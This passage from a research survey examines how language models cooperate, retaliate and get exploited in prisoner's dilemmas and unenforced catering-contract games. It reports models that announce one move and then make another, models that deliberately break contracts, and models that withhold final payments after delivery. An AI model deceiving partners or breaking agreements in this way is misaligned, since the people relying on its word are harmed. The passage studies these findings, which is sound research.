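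GPT-4 had the opposite problem. In the ten-round games of Akata and colleagues, it didn't forgive even one defection by default. It defected throughout even when told in advance that its partner would defect once and then always cooperate. When told instead that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again in round 3.

Refusing to forgive raises a player's score against a partner who goes on cooperating, because each defection then earns the temptation payoff. If the partner also retaliates, both players earn 1 point a round instead of 3.

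### Making a model more agreeable

A more direct test is to make one model more agreeable and see whether partners can take more from it. Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) did this with Mistral-Nemo, a chat model with 12 billion parameters, in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*. For each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), they used contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations, then pushed the activations along it while the model played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. As with persona prompts, the model's weights stayed the same.

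Steering the model towards agreeableness made it much less likely to retaliate. The table gives medians. The first row comes from games with a constant defector and the other two from games with partners who chose at random.

| Behaviour | Unsteered | Steered towards agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with a constant defector | 0% | 44% |
| Defects in response to a defection | 100% | 25% |
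| Cooperates when a partner returns to cooperation | 0% | 75% |

Ong and colleagues gave the payoffs as years in prison. Each player serves 1 year if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves 5. A player who cooperates with a constant defector 44% of the time serves an average of 3.88 years per round. The defector serves an average of 1.68, which is still more than the 1 year each would serve under mutual cooperation. Constant defection gives the defector a better result than mutual cooperation only if the other player cooperates more than two thirds of the time.

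Two models steered towards agreeableness served 60% fewer years in total than an unsteered pair, close to the maximum saving of 67% for two players who would otherwise always defect. But when the two players had different personalities, models steered towards agreeableness or conscientiousness tended to serve more time than their partners.

Agreeableness also made the model more honest. In another version of the game, players announced a move before choosing one. In 70% of cases, the unsteered model chose a different move from the one it had announced. The agreeable version did so in 0% of cases against an altruistic partner and 10% against a selfish one. Its honesty hardly depended on how the partner behaved, which helps a cooperative partner but also gives a selfish one reliable information to exploit.

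Steering towards conscientiousness or openness also reduced the median rate of unprovoked defection to zero, but it raised cooperation with a constant defector by less than steering towards agreeableness did. This suggests that a model can become nicer without becoming as exploitable as agreeableness makes it.

This is good evidence that a large increase in agreeableness can make a model exploitable, but it doesn't show that ordinary assistant training does so. The unsteered model had already had that training, and its median rate of cooperation with a partner that always defected was zero. The steering results also come from one model and one set of payoffs, and strongly steering a model's activations may affect more than the intended trait.

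### Cooperating when partners change

Agreeable models might also be exploitable if they don't cooperate less when cooperation becomes riskier. In the experiment that Gao and Raffo compared their models with, people cooperated about half as often when their partners kept changing, which is sensible because players can't punish a partner they won't meet again. None of the five small models reduced its cooperation nearly as much. Google's Gemma fell the most, from 93% with a fixed partner to 88% with changing partners. Llama and Microsoft's Phi cooperated more when partners changed, with Phi rising from 28% to 50%.

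The moral associations of the word "cooperate" can't explain this result, since the prompt called the two actions Blue and Yellow. But the prompt also described the models as human decision-makers who might find it hard to work out the best strategy, and it is unclear how much the models understood about the change of partners.

The models didn't lose out in this experiment. With supposedly changing partners, they earned between 233 and 300 points over 100 rounds, compared with an average of 157 for people. The models' partners were also language models, which mostly cooperated.

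The agreeable models would probably have done much worse among the human players. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a player who always cooperates with people who cooperate 28.5% of the time earns about 86 points over 100 rounds, while one who always defects earns about 186. These figures assume that people wouldn't change their behaviour in response, but they show how a habit that is harmless among similar models could lose many points against other partners.

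### How recent models respond to defection

The most cooperative models in Affonso's tournament are not the most exploitable. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner cooperated, but only 4.5% after its partner defected. The paper illustrates the model's behaviour with an evidently unusual reply, in which it cooperates despite a defection in the previous round.

These rates give a rough estimate of whether a partner earns more by defecting against each model than by cooperating. Let a be the model's cooperation rate after its partner cooperates and f its rate after its partner defects. With the standard payoffs, a partner who always cooperates earns about 3a per round, and one who always defects earns about 1 + 4f.

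| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Partner earns by always cooperating | Partner earns by always defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 2.78 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 2.51 | 1.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 2.17 | 1.06 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% | 0.32 | 1.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 0.43 | 1.89 |

A partner of Claude Opus 4.6 earns more than twice as much by cooperating as by defecting. Alternating between the two earns (1 + 4a + 3f) / 2, or about 2.42 points per round, which is less than the 2.78 from always cooperating. These estimates assume that each model reacts only to the last move and that the game has no known end. Affonso's rates combine several kinds of cooperation game, and the rates for the frontier models come from relatively few games.

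Llama 3.3 70B is the most clearly exploitable model in the table. It cooperated more after a defection than after cooperation, and a partner does much better by defecting against it. But it cooperated too rarely to count as agreeable.

The models also differ in forgiveness. Affonso says the Claude models' small forgiveness rates prevent permanent mutual defection. But a model that forgives 4.5% of the time has only a 34% chance (1 − 0.955⁹) of cooperating at least once in nine rounds against a constant defector. For Gemini 3 Flash, the chance is about 3%. In ten-round games, neither model forgives often enough to repair most breakdowns in cooperation.

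Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, also found that models moved towards defection when they played against strategies that mostly defect. They used 240 established strategies, far more than most studies. Their evidence on how quickly models react is unreliable because they describe models as slower to adapt than people in the introduction, but report 3.7 rounds for the models and 5.4 for ten human volunteers in the results.

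### Exploitation under a contract

Contracts offer more opportunities for exploitation than a game with two actions. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026), Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol acted as customers and suppliers under catering contracts. Over 11 weeks, the customer made payments and the supplier bought ingredients and delivered dishes, in alternating weeks. Nobody enforced the contract, and the models had instructions to maximise their own utility.

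The models dealt with two kinds of scripted partner. One kept to the contract unless the model broke it. The other never paid or delivered anything. The table shows results for the models as suppliers and for a scripted supplier that also kept to the contract unless the customer broke it.

| Supplier | Broke the contract first with a reliable customer | Profit with a reliable customer | Profit with a customer who never paid |
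|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 42% of games | 53.9 | −19.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16% | 40.7 | −11.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29% | 54.7 | 0.0 |
| Scripted supplier | 3% | 49.0 | 0.0 |

All three models broke the contract when a customer never paid, but Claude and Gemini lost money before they stopped supplying. As customers, the models responded to a supplier's defection in 89.5% to 100% of the relevant games. Claude was again the slowest to respond, complying in 22% of turns after the supplier had defected.

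Claude lost the most to customers who never paid, seemingly because it was slow to respond to defection. Agreeableness is unlikely to explain the losses, since Claude also broke the contract with reliable customers more often than either of the other models.

A model that often defects after its partner does isn't necessarily good at retaliation. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90% of games with reliable suppliers. A model that breaks most contracts anyway will appear to retaliate when its partner happens to break one first.

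These agents exploited their partners more often than they were exploited. They defected about as often when the contract terms were easy to meet, so difficult terms don't explain their behaviour. In a preliminary analysis of their written reasoning, 94% of customer defections and 56% of supplier defections appeared deliberate. The instruction to maximise utility probably contributed to the defections, so the results don't show what the models would do without a selfish goal.

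### Defection in the last round

When GPT-5.6 Sol broke a contract as a customer, it usually withheld the final payment after the supplier had delivered everything. Retaliation can't deter this, because the supplier has nothing left to withhold. The last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma has the same problem.

The Gemini 3 models in Affonso's experiment behaved very differently from Claude in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time through round 9, but never in round 10, when Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time. The Gemini 3 models' explanations often mentioned trust and reputation before the last round, then shifted to strategy and defection.

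Suppose these two models met and cooperated for nine rounds, earning 27 points each. If Gemini then defected and Claude cooperated with a probability of 57%, Gemini would average 3.28 points in the last round and Claude 0.43. Claude would finish with 27.4 points on average, compared with 28 if it had defected too. Claude might be more likely to cooperate after nine friendly rounds, but even if it were certain to, it would finish only 1 point lower than if it had defected. This pairing is hypothetical because Affonso's frontier models played only against fixed strategies.

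The loss is small here because each round is worth the same. It can be much larger when most of the value depends on the last move, as when a customer owes the full price after delivery.

Affonso argues that only "terminal-value cooperation", in which models seem to value cooperation for its own sake, is "robust to endgame exploitation". These models don't cooperate regardless of what their partner does; the Claude models Affonso has in mind retaliate against almost every defection.

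The claim makes sense from the partner's point of view. Someone playing with Claude Opus 4.6 has less reason to fear a last-round defection than someone playing with Gemini 3 Pro, though Claude still defects in 43% of last rounds. But Claude itself isn't protected from a partner's last-round defection, and its willingness to cooperate makes defecting against it profitable. A model that always defects in the last round is a worse partner, but nobody can exploit it in that round.

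Changing the game can reduce defection even where punishment doesn't work. When Sajja and Zimmermann told the models not to break a contract first, or said that they would deal with the same partner again, defection fell sharply, to between 2.8% and 13.1%. If the models expect further dealings, the final payment is no longer the last move. The models earned less when they defected less, because much of their advantage had come from breaking contracts. As suppliers, they earned much less than the scripted supplier, so they also seem to have been worse at making money honestly.

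### Mixed groups and selection

A model's losses to defectors also depend on how many defectors it meets and on how other players treat those defectors. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* includes games between different models. When the actions were named "Cooperate" and "Defect" and the models answered without reasoning, the larger Llama and Qwen models always cooperated with each other. Cooperation collapsed when any of them played Llama-3-8B, which almost always defects in this game.

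The small model gained little by defecting. The distances from equilibrium that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report imply that the larger model cooperated in at most about three of the 50 rounds, on average. After that, both players earned roughly 1 point a round instead of the 3 they would have earned by cooperating. Retaliation limited what the defector could take from the larger models. Their perfect cooperation rate with each other didn't indicate how quickly they would stop cooperating with a defector.

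Losses can last longer when players misunderstand each other's promises. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents announce their moves before choosing them. When the researchers mixed GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, some models treated announcements as commitments, while others treated them as empty talk. The resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

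Breaking a promise in these games sometimes helps the group. In one game, diners split a restaurant bill equally, which gives each a reason to order something expensive. Groups of Llama agents nearly always announced an expensive order and then chose a cheap one, which left everyone better off. Groups of GPT agents broke their promises almost as often but ordered expensive meals. In a mixed group, if the GPT agents kept ordering expensive meals and the Llama agents didn't adjust their own generous ordering, the Llama agents would help pay for the GPT agents' meals.

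Users may also replace models that earn less. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory in which strategies that earn more become more common. Their population began with equal shares of six models, and at each of 1,000 steps a model's share grew or shrank depending on how its payoff compared with the others'.

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, this process drove out GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. By the end, the rest of the population always defected and earned 1 point each, while GPT-4o would have earned 0.47. With *CoopEval*'s payoffs, a player who cooperates at a rate q with constant defectors earns 1 − q, so GPT-4o's score implies that it cooperated about 53% of the time. That is close to the 50% threshold above which its partners would earn more by defecting against it than from mutual cooperation.

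GPT-4o's cooperation came partly from the deliberate randomness described earlier, so this is not clearly selection against niceness. Selection would also have removed a generous model, because neither it nor GPT-4o can punish a defector in a one-shot game.

GPT-4o did much better when its partners could respond to its past behaviour. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it earned 1.75 points per round, close to the six-model average of 1.77. When players changed partners but could see each new partner's history, it earned more than any other model. These differences are small relative to the experimental error, but they suggest that its tendency to cooperate didn't always put it at a disadvantage. Selection in the repeated game also favoured cooperation, raising the population's average payoff from 1.77 to 1.98, almost the 2 points that full cooperation would give.

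Players who never retaliate can harm others as well as themselves, because they make defection profitable. Suppose a population plays ten-round games with the standard payoffs. Some players always cooperate and the rest play tit-for-tat. They all earn 30 points from each other. A newcomer who always defects earns 50 points against an unconditional cooperator and 14 against tit-for-tat. If c is the share of unconditional cooperators, the newcomer does better than the others when

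50c + 14(1 − c) > 30,

which means c > 0.44. Below that share, the players who retaliate make defection unprofitable and so protect those who don't. Above it, defectors can spread.

### Niceness or missing retaliation?

In repeated games, models' failure to retaliate quickly, or at all, explains their losses to defectors better than their niceness does. The large Llama and Qwen models never defected first against each other, yet they gave very little to a partner who defected. Claude Opus 5 often broke contracts first and still lost money to customers who never paid. Llama 2 became exploitable when a longer record stopped it from retaliating, although its training and instructions were the same.

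Results from the coin game that Piche and colleagues used for training support this explanation. Both kinds of cooperative model did well with copies of themselves, but against greedy opponents, the kind that had learned to retaliate earned about 50% more than the other.

Nice players still lose out when they have no chance to respond to a defection. In a one-shot game, or in the last round of a longer one, a player who cooperates with a defector scores 1 point less under the standard payoffs than by defecting, and the defector scores 4 more. Better retaliation can't prevent that loss, so the player can only defect too, choose partners more carefully, or rely on reputations and enforceable agreements.

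Making models more agreeable may also weaken their retaliation, as it did in Mistral-Nemo. A model that often cooperates with friendly partners may retaliate quickly when a partner defects, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, or may cooperate unconditionally, which makes it easy to exploit. A developer who wants a cooperative agent would therefore need to check how it responds to constant defection, occasional defection and partners who change their behaviour.
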